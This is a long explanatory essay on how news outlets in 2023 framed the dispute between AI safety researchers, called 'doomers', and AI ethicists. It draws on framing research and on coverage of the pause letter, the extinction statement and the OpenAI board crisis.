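# How the press framed AI doomers and AI ethicists in 2023

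## The two groups, the events of 2023 and what a news frame is

Media attention to the dangers of artificial intelligence rose sharply in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Newspapers, magazines and broadcasters often presented the debate as a quarrel between two groups. One group warned that AI could end humanity. Reporters and social media users called these people "doomers", a label that many of them reject. The other group studied harm that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance and exploited labor, and the press called its members "AI ethicists".

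### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics is research and advocacy on the present harms of AI. The mathematician Olle Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) lists among the field's subjects deepfakes, intellectual property, privacy, AI's energy use, and bias and its effect on social justice. AI safety is research on keeping advanced AI systems under control. Its researchers worry most about a system that matches or exceeds human abilities, pursues goals at odds with human values, and takes power from humanity or wipes it out. They call this an existential risk.

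*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. It traces AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, though most people now in the field joined to prevent an existential catastrophe. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) explain much of the thinking in AI safety to general readers.

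Much of the disagreement is about how likely it is that someone will build agents that people cannot control. AI safety researchers generally think continued progress will eventually make this possible, while AI ethicists tend to put the chance of it happening in the foreseeable future near zero. Bristow and colleagues also find that the two groups differ in values. AI safety researchers give great weight to future generations, while AI ethicists put people who are already disadvantaged first. Yet Bristow and colleagues call the picture of two camps a caricature. Researchers within each field disagree with one another, many people hold views from both, and the two groups support many of the same policies.

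The open dispute was mostly about attention. The distraction claim is that talk of extinction draws attention, money and regulation away from present harms. Häggström, who works mostly on the safety side, had expected each field to accuse the other of this, but found that the complaint came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists. Häggström also doubts that the two fields compete for a fixed pool of attention, since alarm about one kind of risk may raise interest in the other.

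The most prominent AI ethicists in the press were Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Emily Bender, who helped write "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru and Mitchell had worked on AI ethics at Google. The best-known person giving extinction warnings (public claims that AI might wipe out humanity) was Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks. Hinton was relatively new to AI safety. He told Cade Metz of The New York Times that he had until recently thought smarter-than-human AI was 30 to 50 years away, or more. He did not want AI development to stop, and said in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* that AI would bring more benefits than risks in the shorter term.

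### What reporters were covering in 2023

- 28 March: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, released the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), though the institute's own page bears the date 22 March. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and it eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures.
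- 31 March: The "Stochastic Parrots" authors replied. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, wrote that the letter dwelt on imagined machine minds and ignored what companies were doing to people now.
- 1 May: The New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. According to Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google*, Hinton objected that the article implied a wish to criticize Google.
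- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 signers, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
- 1–2 November: The British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. There 28 countries, among them the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration* (2023).
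- 17–29 November: OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return, the company agreed to it within days, and Altman formally resumed the post on 29 November.

The last of these events shows how much room reporters had in presenting a story. OpenAI's (2023) announcement gave one reason for the dismissal, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and mentioned no dispute over safety. In the Associated Press article *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*, O'Brien (2023) noted that the directors had refused to be more specific. The article also contrasted Altman, as the face of AI's rapid commercialization, with directors who had deep reservations about its safety. That contrast may well have been fair, but the reporter still chose to put it near the top, and media researchers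 study such choices as framing.

### What a frame is

The communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". Salient here means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. The selection promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment, a remedy, or some combination of these.

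The pause letter and the reply to it each define a problem, name its cause, make a moral judgment and propose a remedy. The letter warns that people may lose control of powerful machines and blames a race among labs. It says unelected tech leaders must not make decisions about this risk for everyone, and it calls for a pause, safety rules and new regulators. The reply objects to exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media and concentrated power, and blames the pursuit of profit. It holds the builders of AI systems responsible for what those systems produce, and it calls for regulation that forces companies to disclose how they build their systems.

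What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman's example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Given this wording, 72% chose the certain program. When the wording was instead that 400 people would die under that program, 22% chose it.

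Entman's definition does not list which frames to look for in the news. Semetko and Valkenburg (2000), in *Framing European Politics*, took five frames from earlier research and measured them in Dutch newspapers and television news around a 1997 summit of European leaders. They wrote 20 yes-or-no questions, and in a test sample their four coders agreed on 92% to 100% of the answers. A story's score for each frame is the average of the answers to that frame's questions, from 0 (frame absent) to 1 (fully present).

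| Frame | What the story emphasizes | One of the coders' questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who caused a problem or should solve it | Does the story suggest a solution? | 0.50 |
| Conflict | Disagreement between people, groups or institutions | Does one side reproach another? | 0.39 |
| Economic consequences | Gains, losses and costs | Does it mention financial losses or gains? | 0.18 |
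| Human interest | A person's experience or an emotional angle | Does it put a human face on the issue? | 0.17 |
| Morality | Religious or moral prescriptions | Does it contain a moral message? | 0.02 |

In Dutch political news, serious outlets used the conflict frame more than sensationalist ones did. NRC Handelsblad, the most sober of the four newspapers, scored 0.49 on conflict, and the more sensationalist Telegraaf scored 0.32. These figures don't provide a baseline for stories about AI, but they are evidence against treating conflict framing as a tabloid habit.

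An invented case shows how the same facts can be reported in two of these frames. The city of Harwick uses an AI program to screen applications for housing aid. An audit finds that the program wrongly rejected 200 people and that city officials had waived testing before they bought it. At a public hearing, an AI ethicist, Ana Reyes, and an AI safety researcher, Paul Lind, both urge the council to suspend the program and require independent tests. Reyes adds that talk of extinction is a distraction, and Lind adds that future systems could escape human control.

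A reporter who chooses the conflict frame might write:

> **AI experts clash at Harwick hearing.** Two researchers disagreed on Tuesday about what people should fear from artificial intelligence. Ana Reyes dismissed talk of human extinction as a distraction from families who had lost housing aid. Paul Lind told the same hearing that future systems could escape human control.

With the responsibility frame, the article becomes:

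> Harwick city officials waived testing of an AI program that wrongly denied housing aid to 200 applicants, according to an audit. Two researchers urged the council on Tuesday to suspend the program and require independent tests before the city uses it again.

Neither article contains a false sentence. The first offers no remedy and omits that Reyes and Lind wanted the same thing from the council. The second omits that they disagreed and that they belong to different fields.

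### Three questions about a frame

Someone who objects to the first Harwick article might be claiming that papers keep running stories like it, that it misrepresents Reyes and Lind, or that it leaves readers with wrong beliefs, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A handful of striking articles is not enough to show that a frame exists in the coverage at large. The researcher has to sample articles without choosing them for their fit, fix the coding rules in advance, check that separate coders agree, and report how often the frame appears. Semetko and Valkenburg call starting from a fixed list of frames the deductive approach, and they concede that it can overlook any frame missing from the list. For example, *The Many Morals of AI*, a study of AI news from October 2026, sorts moral keywords into caution and innovation, with both "ethics" and "safety" under caution. This puts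 the two groups on the same side, so the study would not detect a feud between them.

The inductive approach starts without a list of frames and finds them in the texts. It is slow by hand and hard to repeat, but software has made it practical on a larger scale. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) used a statistical model of word meanings to find AI frames in news and on Twitter. Components of AI systems, such as smart-home devices, were relatively more prominent in the news, while social issues, such as European law, were more prominent on Twitter. A dispute that dominates social media may therefore get much less news coverage.

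Small coding decisions also change the results. Semetko and Valkenburg's conflict questions include whether a story refers to two or more sides, so a calm article that gives both views scores partly as conflict. *Finding frames with BERT* (2024) asks instead about "negative interaction" between two sides. One expert coder in *Human Interest or Conflict?* (2024), a study of television programs, wanted a "no frame" option after having to pick a frame where none fitted. When *Clash of the models* (2026) offered that option, the coders used it for 68.3% of items and found conflict in only 4.2%. But its questions concern single paragraphs, and most paragraphs in an article about a clash can contain no conflict.

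A frame's accuracy depends on facts outside the article. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses one source of such facts, networks of researchers who have written papers together. If there were few links between the fields, that would support a story about two separate communities, but it would not show hostility, since people who never write together may simply have no dealings with each other.

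What people said is better evidence of hostility, and the documents of 2023 contain plenty of it. In their reply to the pause letter, Gebru and colleagues accused it of "fearmongering" and called the philosophy behind it, longtermism, a dangerous ideology. Reporters did not invent that conflict. But the reply also endorsed some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, and the letter's first footnote cites "Stochastic Parrots". The Center for AI Safety wrote in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it was crucial to address harms people already feel. The Bletchley Declaration likewise names fairness and bias as well as catastrophic harm. A report of the quarrel that leaves this out can be factually correct but still describe people's positions poorly.

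Factual errors are a different problem from framing. The TechCrunch article *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter* placed all four of the reply's authors at the DAIR Institute, Gebru's research organization. Their statement lists only Gebru there, with Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major at the University of Washington and Mitchell at the AI company Hugging Face. Correcting the affiliations would not have changed the article's conflict frame.

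The third question is whether a frame changes readers' minds. Entman cautions that its presence in a text "does not guarantee" any influence. Readers' existing beliefs can make them notice a buried remark or overlook a repeated one. The cleanest test is an experiment that randomly assigns readers one of two versions of an article and then asks everyone the same questions. With the Harwick articles, a researcher could ask how much readers trust AI researchers and whether they favor mandatory testing. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in answers larger than chance would come from the articles. A poll in which public worry rose during 2023 cannot isolate the effect of framing, because the people who read the coverage were also living through the events and trying ChatGPT.

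## How outlets named and divided the camps

Journalists had divided AI researchers into camps before ChatGPT existed. In the Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, Piper (2022) wrote that some teams worked on AI ethics, especially privacy and bias, such as a system that refuses women the credit limit it would give a man with identical qualifications. Other teams worked on alignment, which Piper described as the risk that human oversight fails as AI systems become more powerful. The headline presented the two factions as deeply divided but both trying to prevent harm from AI.

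Many of the journalists and commentators who divided the field into camps in 2023 left out that common purpose. They also disagreed about how many camps there were, what separated them and who belonged in each.

### Rival maps

The news site Semafor published *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* on 31 March 2023, three days after the pause letter. Despite the title, its reporters mostly sorted worries instead of people. They listed killer robots, job loss, bias, privacy and national security, and warned that the message that AI is dangerous "can't be lumped into one category". A list of worries has an advantage over a list of camps, because one person can hold several worries at once.

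Semafor used less even-handed names in its list. "Killer robots" is a phrase from film, and the reporters explained it with *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Their example of a believer was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had written in Time that stopping dangerous AI might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They gave the other worries ordinary policy names and illustrated them with real cases, such as checkout cashiers who lost their jobs and the surveillance of Uyghurs in China. Readers therefore saw the extinction risk presented as science fiction before they saw any argument for it.

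The Wall Street Journal used no camp names when it described its September podcast episode *How Worried Should You Be About an AI Apocalypse?* (2023). It asked whether AI could "wipe out humanity or enforce dangerous biases" and promised to explain the divisions within the AI sector. This is the same division as Piper's, put as a question about risks. The only people it named as debating those risks were Sam Altman and Elon Musk. It named no AI ethicist, even though bias is AI ethicists' main concern.

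Other writers used more than two groups. In July, Fortune China's *人工智能辩论的五大思想流派* ("The five schools of thought in the AI debate", 2023) sorted experts by temperament and motive into ecstatic true believers, profiteers, curious creators, alarmist activists and global governance advocates. The article criticized sensational coverage, counting more than 200 breathless articles in May alone in each of The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times, but its own labels "alarmist" and "profiteer" are hardly calmer. These labels also don't show what people believe about AI, since someone can be alarmed by either extinction or biased policing.

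The fullest 2023 account of the camps is *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023), an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders for The New York Times. Their "doomsayers" fear that AI will wipe out humanity. Schneier and Sanders equated this group with "the A.I. safety people" and included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in it. Their "reformers" are the AI ethicists, among them Safiya Umoja Noble, Rumman Chowdhury and Cathy O'Neil. Their "warriors" talk about national security and competition with China, some out of real concern and others for money.

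Schneier and Sanders suggested telling the groups apart by their vocabulary. One group talks about safety, another about ethics or integrity, and others about security or economics. They also acknowledged that doomsayers and reformers both want AI to serve human interests, and that society can work on more than one problem at a time.

But the essay also explicitly sides with the reformers. It calls their concerns well documented and urgent, and describes the doomsayers' position as hype and "a misguided bet with our future". It introduces the reformers through their research and their experience of discrimination, but the doomsayers partly through rich sympathizers, including Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It also brings up Musk's reported views on who should have children, which have no bearing on whether Hinton is right about AI. Opinion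 writers are free to take sides, but a newcomer who used this essay to learn who was who would also have absorbed its judgment of each camp.

A third group does explain alliances that look strange on a two-sided map. If the third group is people who want AI to advance faster, each pair of groups shares something that the remaining group rejects:

- AI ethicists and people who give extinction warnings both think AI companies need stricter rules.
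- AI ethicists and enthusiasts both think extinction is the wrong thing to worry about now.
- Enthusiasts and people who give extinction warnings both expect very capable AI fairly soon.

At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI posed an existential threat. Yann LeCun of Meta and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them. LeCun saw the dangers as technical problems that engineers would solve, while Mitchell thought job losses and disinformation mattered more. A report that called them both "the skeptics" would have hidden this difference.

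### What "doomer" covered

"Doomer" was internet slang before it was a label in AI coverage. It described people who expected problems such as peak oil or environmental collapse to bring down civilization, and it carried a suggestion of having given up. Applied to AI, the word has at least three meanings, which the explanatory web page *What is an "AI doomer"?* separates by how likely a person thinks extinction is:

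| Belief about extinction caused by AI | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it | Many AI researchers, policy analysts and heads of AI companies |
| Highly probable, but still worth trying to prevent | Yudkowsky and others at MIRI |
| Inevitable, so prevention is pointless | Few people, though the word often has this sense in talk about climate change |

Readers who knew "doomer" from climate debates would probably have assumed the last meaning, which fits almost nobody in the AI debate.

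Some journalists used "doomer" in its broadest sense. In August 2023, Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* applied "AI Doomers" to the more than 350 signers of the extinction statement, including Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The label thus covered both men, who were building advanced AI, as well as people who wanted everyone to stop building it.

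Signing the extinction statement is not enough to identify someone as a doomer. A signer could believe that the risk is 2% and that careful companies should continue, or that it is 90% and that governments should close the laboratories. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, described the signers more plainly in The New York Times as executives, researchers and engineers working in AI. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* also counted ethicists among them. If that is right, calling all the signers doomers puts some ethicists in the camp they supposedly oppose.

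When one word covers all of these people, readers can't tell what each of them wants or stands to gain. A reader told that a doomer is advising a senator doesn't know whether the senator will hear a case for a worldwide ban or for safety rules that OpenAI would welcome. An executive who warns about AI may gain from the impression that the company's product is immensely powerful, or from rules that burden smaller rivals. A university professor who gives the same warning has no such product to sell. The shared label leads readers who distrust the executive to distrust the professor too, and it makes the executive more credible because of the professor's reputation.

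In *The end of business class AI doomerism*, the writer Max Read used the phrase "business class AI doomerism" to distinguish the extinction talk of managers and investors from that of other doomers. The phrase is mocking, but more informative than "doomer" alone. Read expected managers and investors to support such talk less after the OpenAI crisis. He pointed out that Sam Altman's Senate testimony had already focused more on problems like disinformation than on existential risk, and that Altman's main contribution had been to speed up the release of AI products.

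Some people close to the debate objected to the word "doomer". *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, argued against using it. Its author had assumed that a doomer was someone who put the chance of catastrophe above about 80%, but then asked a few people at a party and found that they understood the word in different ways. That is a small sample, but journalists' use of the word varied in the same way.

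The author's larger objection was that "doomer" turns an estimate into an identity, which people tend to defend rather than revise when they see new evidence. The author also had the impression that outsiders used the label more than the people it described, and noted that it sounds like "boomer", as in the dismissive "OK boomer". The post suggested using "AI pessimist" instead, or stating the probability a person gives. This is good advice for an article with room to explain, but it helps less in a headline or social media post, where a writer wants one word and no neutral one had caught on.

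Other writers used "doomer" as an insult, which makes it a loaded word even for reporters who mean it neutrally. Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* called the idea that AI could cause human extinction an "extreme ideology" and ran under a joking department name that attributed "AI doomerism" to funding by a cult.

The name "AI safety" is no more stable. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, written by someone who works in the field, describes a researcher who claimed to do "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". It suggests that the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier. It also jokes that AI ethicists mistake AI safety researchers for accelerationists, people who want AI developed faster, while accelerationists mistake the same researchers for AI ethicists.

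AI safety researchers have also divided themselves in ways the press rarely reported. In *Reform AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson divided them by doctrine. He described an "Orthodox" branch whose members expect a few elite engineers to decide humanity's fate within a decade or two, and who therefore think climate change and the future of democracy hardly matter by comparison. Aaronson thought that a large share of the safety researchers in universities and companies belonged to a "Reform" branch instead. A later discussion, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, divided the community by policy. One participant welcomed a split between people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for a time, and people who don't, because the two groups were "trying to do very different things". Because both groups had shared one name, some people inside the camp,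 as well as readers outside it, had missed that disagreement.

### Objections to dividing people into camps

In her July 2023 essay *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", objected to the story of a split. Calling the divide a schism implies that the two camps were once united, which anyone can check against the historical record.

The history supports Bender. Bristow and colleagues trace the two fields to different disciplines and add that in many cases their members have not substantively interacted. The fields were never one movement that broke apart, as "schism" implies. The error matters because it suggests they should reunite, which makes little sense for fields with different questions and methods. The objection applies less to "camps" or "factions", which imply a present division without saying how it came about. It does not rule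 out Piper's 2022 headline, for instance.

Bristow and colleagues make a broader case, and begin with the vocabulary. They find a fault in each of the usual names:

- "Near-term" is wrong for bias and inequality, which will be around for the foreseeable future, and it can make the people who study them sound shortsighted.
- "Long-term" is wrong for loss of control, which may cause serious harm within a decade, and it can make the people who study it sound farsighted.
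- "Ethics" is misleading as the name of one side, because a duty to future generations is an ethical position too.
- "Safety" is misleading if it refers only to extinction, because a person whom the police arrest on the word of a biased system is not safe.
- "Alignment" can work as a euphemism. To call a biased hiring decision a "misalignment" makes it sound like an engineering tolerance.

Editors can easily pass these faults on to readers. An editor who writes "near-term harms" for brevity unintentionally implies that the harms will soon be over.

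They also object that two camps cannot represent all the disagreements. People differ over whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether intelligence is a measurable quantity, whether AI companies have undemocratic amounts of power, and whether freely downloadable models are dangerous. A person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the others. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, fit neither camp comfortably, and they aren't enthusiasts like Silicon Valley investors either. Like AI ethicists, they criticized the pause letter for presenting a speculative risk, and they later became best known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology", transformative in the way that electricity was.

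Bristow and colleagues also fear that repeating the picture of two camps could make it true. Political scientists call the process in which people's opinions fall into exclusive groups "ideological sorting," and regard it as a risk factor for destructive conflict. Sorting leaves fewer people who share some of each group's views and can explain one group to the other. The worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from politics and from disputes over issues such as climate change and COVID-19. Bristow and colleagues did not measure whether coverage of AI had this effect on researchers.

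At least one ordinary reader made a similar complaint. In *The Singularity is Nigh!* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell republished a 2023 essay from The Economist about the rift over AI. A commenter called it "a Crayola line drawing of a complex nature scene" and accused Farrell of inventing factions. That accusation goes too far for the field as a whole, since AI ethicists and AI safety researchers have their own institutions and sometimes criticized each other by name, but the complaint about crudeness is harder to answer.

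Labels can be defended on the grounds that outsiders need some guide to the groups, even a crude one. Michel Justen of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism worked from this premise in *A guide to the AI tribes*, a talk to incoming AI reporters. Justen argued that the groups' worldviews affect where billions of dollars go, which policies legislators write and what the public believes. A reporter who has never heard of effective altruism will miss that an AI company, a think tank and a critic of both may share funders or friends. Justen's own employer is an example of such ties. Justen disclosed at the start of the talk that the Tarbell Center gets money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that plays a large part in the story.

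Justen also set criteria for a tribe. Its members must see AI as more than a product or a job, share core beliefs, feel some camaraderie, and have common infrastructure such as conferences, funders or online forums. These criteria improve on most of the 2023 maps because other people can apply them and dispute the result. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is influential but does not qualify as a tribe, since nobody holds conferences or lobbies for it. Justen leaves out "China hawks" because people with opposite policies all claim that theirs will beat China. This directly challenges Schneier and Sanders's category of "warriors", which is based largely on such talk.

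Even Bristow and colleagues needed names for the camps. They capitalized "Ethics" and "Alignment" throughout to mark them as stereotypes, and advised hurried readers to skip the description and go straight to the debunking. The conference version of their paper used "two overlapping communities", a phrase short enough for a news story. Justen took a similar view, telling reporters that the tribal lens was important to put on and also to take off. A label does little harm if the reporter also states what the person believes and wants, and most of the damage comes when the reporter uses the label instead.

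### "Doomers" and "boomers"

Because OpenAI's board gave so little explanation for removing Altman, many reporters explained it as a clash of worldviews. The Australian site Crikey observed at the time that analysts, lacking information, had "jemmied" the firing into familiar stories, including a fight between optimists and doomers.

The day after the firing, Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) contrasted the "scholar-engineers" who invented modern AI and believed in both its powers and its risks with the entrepreneurs and venture capitalists who funded and sold it. The article does not use the word "doomer". It divides people by their jobs and incentives, which a reporter can check more easily than their beliefs about the end of the world.

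The rhyming labels "doomers" and "boomers" proved more attractive. On 19 November The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* divided Silicon Valley into "doomers", who think unchecked AI could threaten humanity and want stricter regulation, and "boomers", who play down that fear and stress the benefits. The subheading in the magazine's own edition was "Doomers and boomers are fighting for AI dominance". Asia Business Daily's *Altman Dismissal Crisis as Result of Culture War* soon relayed the labels to readers in South Korea.

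The Economist added a commercial explanation that earlier accounts of the camps lacked. Its doomers were early leaders in the AI race, with plenty of money and proprietary models. Its boomers tended to be smaller companies trying to catch up, and they preferred open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse. Strict rules would therefore benefit the leaders at the expense of the smaller companies. The magazine noted that none of the companies behind the extinction statement had paused its own work. It also acknowledged exceptions to the pattern, such as Meta, a giant that released its models openly.

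This analysis extended "doomer" well beyond Yudkowsky to include rich companies with products to protect. It also put the AI company Hugging Face on the boomer side because the company had argued for less restrictive regulation. Margaret Mitchell, one of the AI ethicists who answered the pause letter with a call for regulation, worked there. Dividing people into only two camps puts Mitchell uncomfortably close to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who listed "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the enemies of progress.

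Goudarzi (2023), in *A tale of two camps*, quoted Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic, who wrote of "two ideological extremes" within OpenAI, one eager to sell AI and the other afraid of it. This may be a fair account of one company. AI ethicists had no seat on OpenAI's board, so a reporter had little reason to include them in a story about its quarrels. The problem arose when writers applied the company's division to the whole debate. On 30 November, Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) said there were "broadly, two schools of thought" about the potential dangers of AI research. One feared an all-powerful AI, and the other, led by LeCun, thought such fears overblown. This general account of AI's dangers left out bias, surveillance and labor.

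Altman's place on these maps shows how much depended on the mapmaker:

| Map | Camps | Where Altman appears | Where AI ethicists appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling Stone India, August 2023 | AI Doomers and the women who warned earlier | Doomer | Among those who warned earlier |
| Schneier and Sanders, September 2023 | Doomsayers, reformers, warriors | Warrior | Reformers |
| Axios, 18 November 2023 | Scholar-engineers and entrepreneurs | On the commercial side | Nowhere |
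| The Economist, 19 November 2023 | Doomers and boomers | In sympathy with both | Nowhere |
| Columbia Journalism Review, 30 November 2023 | Those who fear powerful AI and accelerationists | On the side of speed | Nowhere |

Altman's public position did not change much in four months. He had warned of extinction, asked Congress for regulation and released products quickly, and each writer emphasized whichever of these fit their way of dividing the camps.

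Gina Helfrich, an AI ethicist at the University of Edinburgh, objected within days to the new pair of labels, "doomers" and "boomers". In *Casting new light on the war between AI 'doomers' and 'boomers'*, first published in The Scotsman on 22 November, Helfrich pointed out that both groups believe artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities, is close. Helfrich held a "third perspective" that such AI is nowhere near, extinction is a distraction, and regulators should deal with existing harms. These included psychological injuries to gig workers who clean up AI output, persistent bias, and AI models' water use and carbon emissions. The summary above the University of Edinburgh's copy of the essay calls a division into two camps "overly simplistic".

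Helfrich's complaint points to a gap in the labels "doomer" and "boomer", which sort people by whether they want AI development to go slower or faster. An AI ethicist may agree with the doomers about regulation and with the boomers about extinction, so neither label fits. Readers who knew only these labels could conclude that anyone unworried by extinction must want less regulation. Helfrich's account corrected this omission, but it was also partisan about the doomers. It described them as "consumed with anxiety" and illustrated their fears with a thought experiment about an AI that turns people into paperclips.

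The pairing of doomers and accelerationists lasted into 2024. In Prospect, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman explained the OpenAI crisis as a debate between the two groups. He cited Timnit Gebru as a critic who had helped coin a name for the ideologies behind both, and ended by arguing for more attention to bias and to whom AI systems leave out. The column gave the AI ethicists' view as Zuckerman's own opinion but did not present ethicists as a separate camp. In February 2024, the headline of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) used the phrase "doom or boom". Srinivas Narayanan, an OpenAI vice president, took neither position in the article, responding to "the doomer view" with "I just don't know".

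Headlines still use "doomer", but the word has not settled on one meaning. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) appeared in The Atlantic with a summary that called these voices "more panicked—and harder to dismiss", so the magazine was using the old mocking name for people it now took more seriously. A more recent Vox article reserves "doomers" for people who think AI is all but certain to cause extinction unless someone radically constrains its development. It places them at one end of a continuum, with accelerationists at the other and the leading companies at points in between. Anthropic no longer counts as a doomer under that definition, though The Economist had counted its chief executive among the doomers in 2023.

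<!-- Note to the editor: this section leaves out the April 2023 "Doomsday to utopia" guide (S6) and the text of Bender's "schism" essay (S10). The originals were refused as "not to be used", the researcher left both for you to decide, and no decision was recorded. The pages also held nothing on the March 2024 New Yorker article, and the 2026 news search was not run. -->

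## How a dispute about risk became a story of personal feuds

Many reports in 2023 sorted researchers into camps and also presented the debate as a quarrel between named people. This approach, usually called personalization, explains a disagreement by who the opponents are, what they think of each other and what they stand to gain, which leaves less space for the evidence they disagree about.

### How a disagreement becomes a feud story

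At the invented hearing in Harwick, Ana Reyes and Paul Lind both urged the council to suspend a faulty housing-aid program. Suppose a reporter stops each of them afterwards and asks about the other. Reyes remarks that billionaires pay for Lind's research, and Lind says that Reyes doesn't understand the technology. The article might now begin:

> **AI experts trade insults at Harwick hearing.** Ana Reyes accused Paul Lind on Tuesday of serving the billionaires who fund AI safety research. Lind shot back that Reyes does not understand the technology.

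The families who lost housing aid have disappeared from the story, and so has the suspension that both researchers wanted. The reporter took four steps to get there, and coverage of the pause letter has examples of each:

1. Choose people whom readers recognize. The headline of The Star's *Elon Musk’s AI letter is a ‘hot mess’ of hype, say critics* (2023) credited the letter to Musk, who was one of many signers. The Future of Life Institute wrote it, and its president, Max Tegmark, said Musk had no role in the drafting.
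2. Quote each side on the other. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that Emily Bender had called some of the letter's claims "unhinged".
3. Describe motives. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefit the institute's supporters, and Tegmark answered a suspicion that Musk wanted to slow down competitors.
4. Leave out what the two sides agree on. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentioned that the ethicists supported some of the letter's measures, but did not name any.

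Motives can be relevant. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. (Reuters first called it the primary donor and later corrected this.) Someone deciding whether to trust a petition may reasonably want to know who pays its organizers. But a reader can't tell from the donor's identity whether a system stronger than GPT-4 would be dangerous.

### The reply to the pause letter

Bender and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors published their joint reply on 31 March, but criticism of the letter had started earlier. On 29 March, Fortune (2023) quoted Bender's objection that the harms of language models had never been about AI being too powerful, along with another critic who thought a government pause would be anticompetitive and bad for innovation. Bender wanted regulators to act on AI companies, while the other critic wanted governments not to intervene, so readers could learn little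 about either one's beliefs from the phrase "critics of the letter".

TechCrunch's headline had the ethicists "fire back", and other outlets chose similar verbs. The articles under those headlines differed a good deal in what they kept:

| Report | Substantive claims it kept | Substantive claims it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | It is unclear what counts as more powerful than GPT-4; AI can worsen existential threats without reaching human-level intelligence; Tegmark takes both short-term and long-term risks seriously | The rules that each side wanted, apart from the pause |
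| Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* | Both sides support watermarks; the institute acknowledges bias, misinformation and harm to workers; the letter asks for outside audits | The ethicists' demand that companies disclose training data; their demand that the people most affected have a say |
| PC Gamer | The three present harms that the ethicists listed; their call for transparency and accountability | Which measures both sides support; any answer from the institute |
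| Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* | Critics want disclosure of training data and laws on where companies can use language models; two leading signers worry about concentrated power | The letter's support for watermarks and new regulators |

The omissions at Reuters may have been innocent. Its story does not mention the joint reply, which appeared the same day, so the reporter may not have seen it in time. Fox Business and PC Gamer then both reused what Mitchell had told Reuters, including that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have", and a complaint from Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut that some important risks do not get "Hollywood-level attention". Neither repeated Tegmark's remark that both kinds of risk matter. Someone who read all three articles would have seen the same two criticisms three times, and might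 have mistaken them for a larger wave of attacks.

A combative headline is poor evidence of what an article contains. Fox Business used the word "slam" in its headline, but its article was the most conciliatory of the four. It quoted the ethicists' sentence of agreement in full in its second paragraph. It also asked the institute for comment and printed the passage from the institute's FAQ that thanks scholars who work on present harms. It left out the ethicists' attack on longtermism, probably the most hostile part of their statement.

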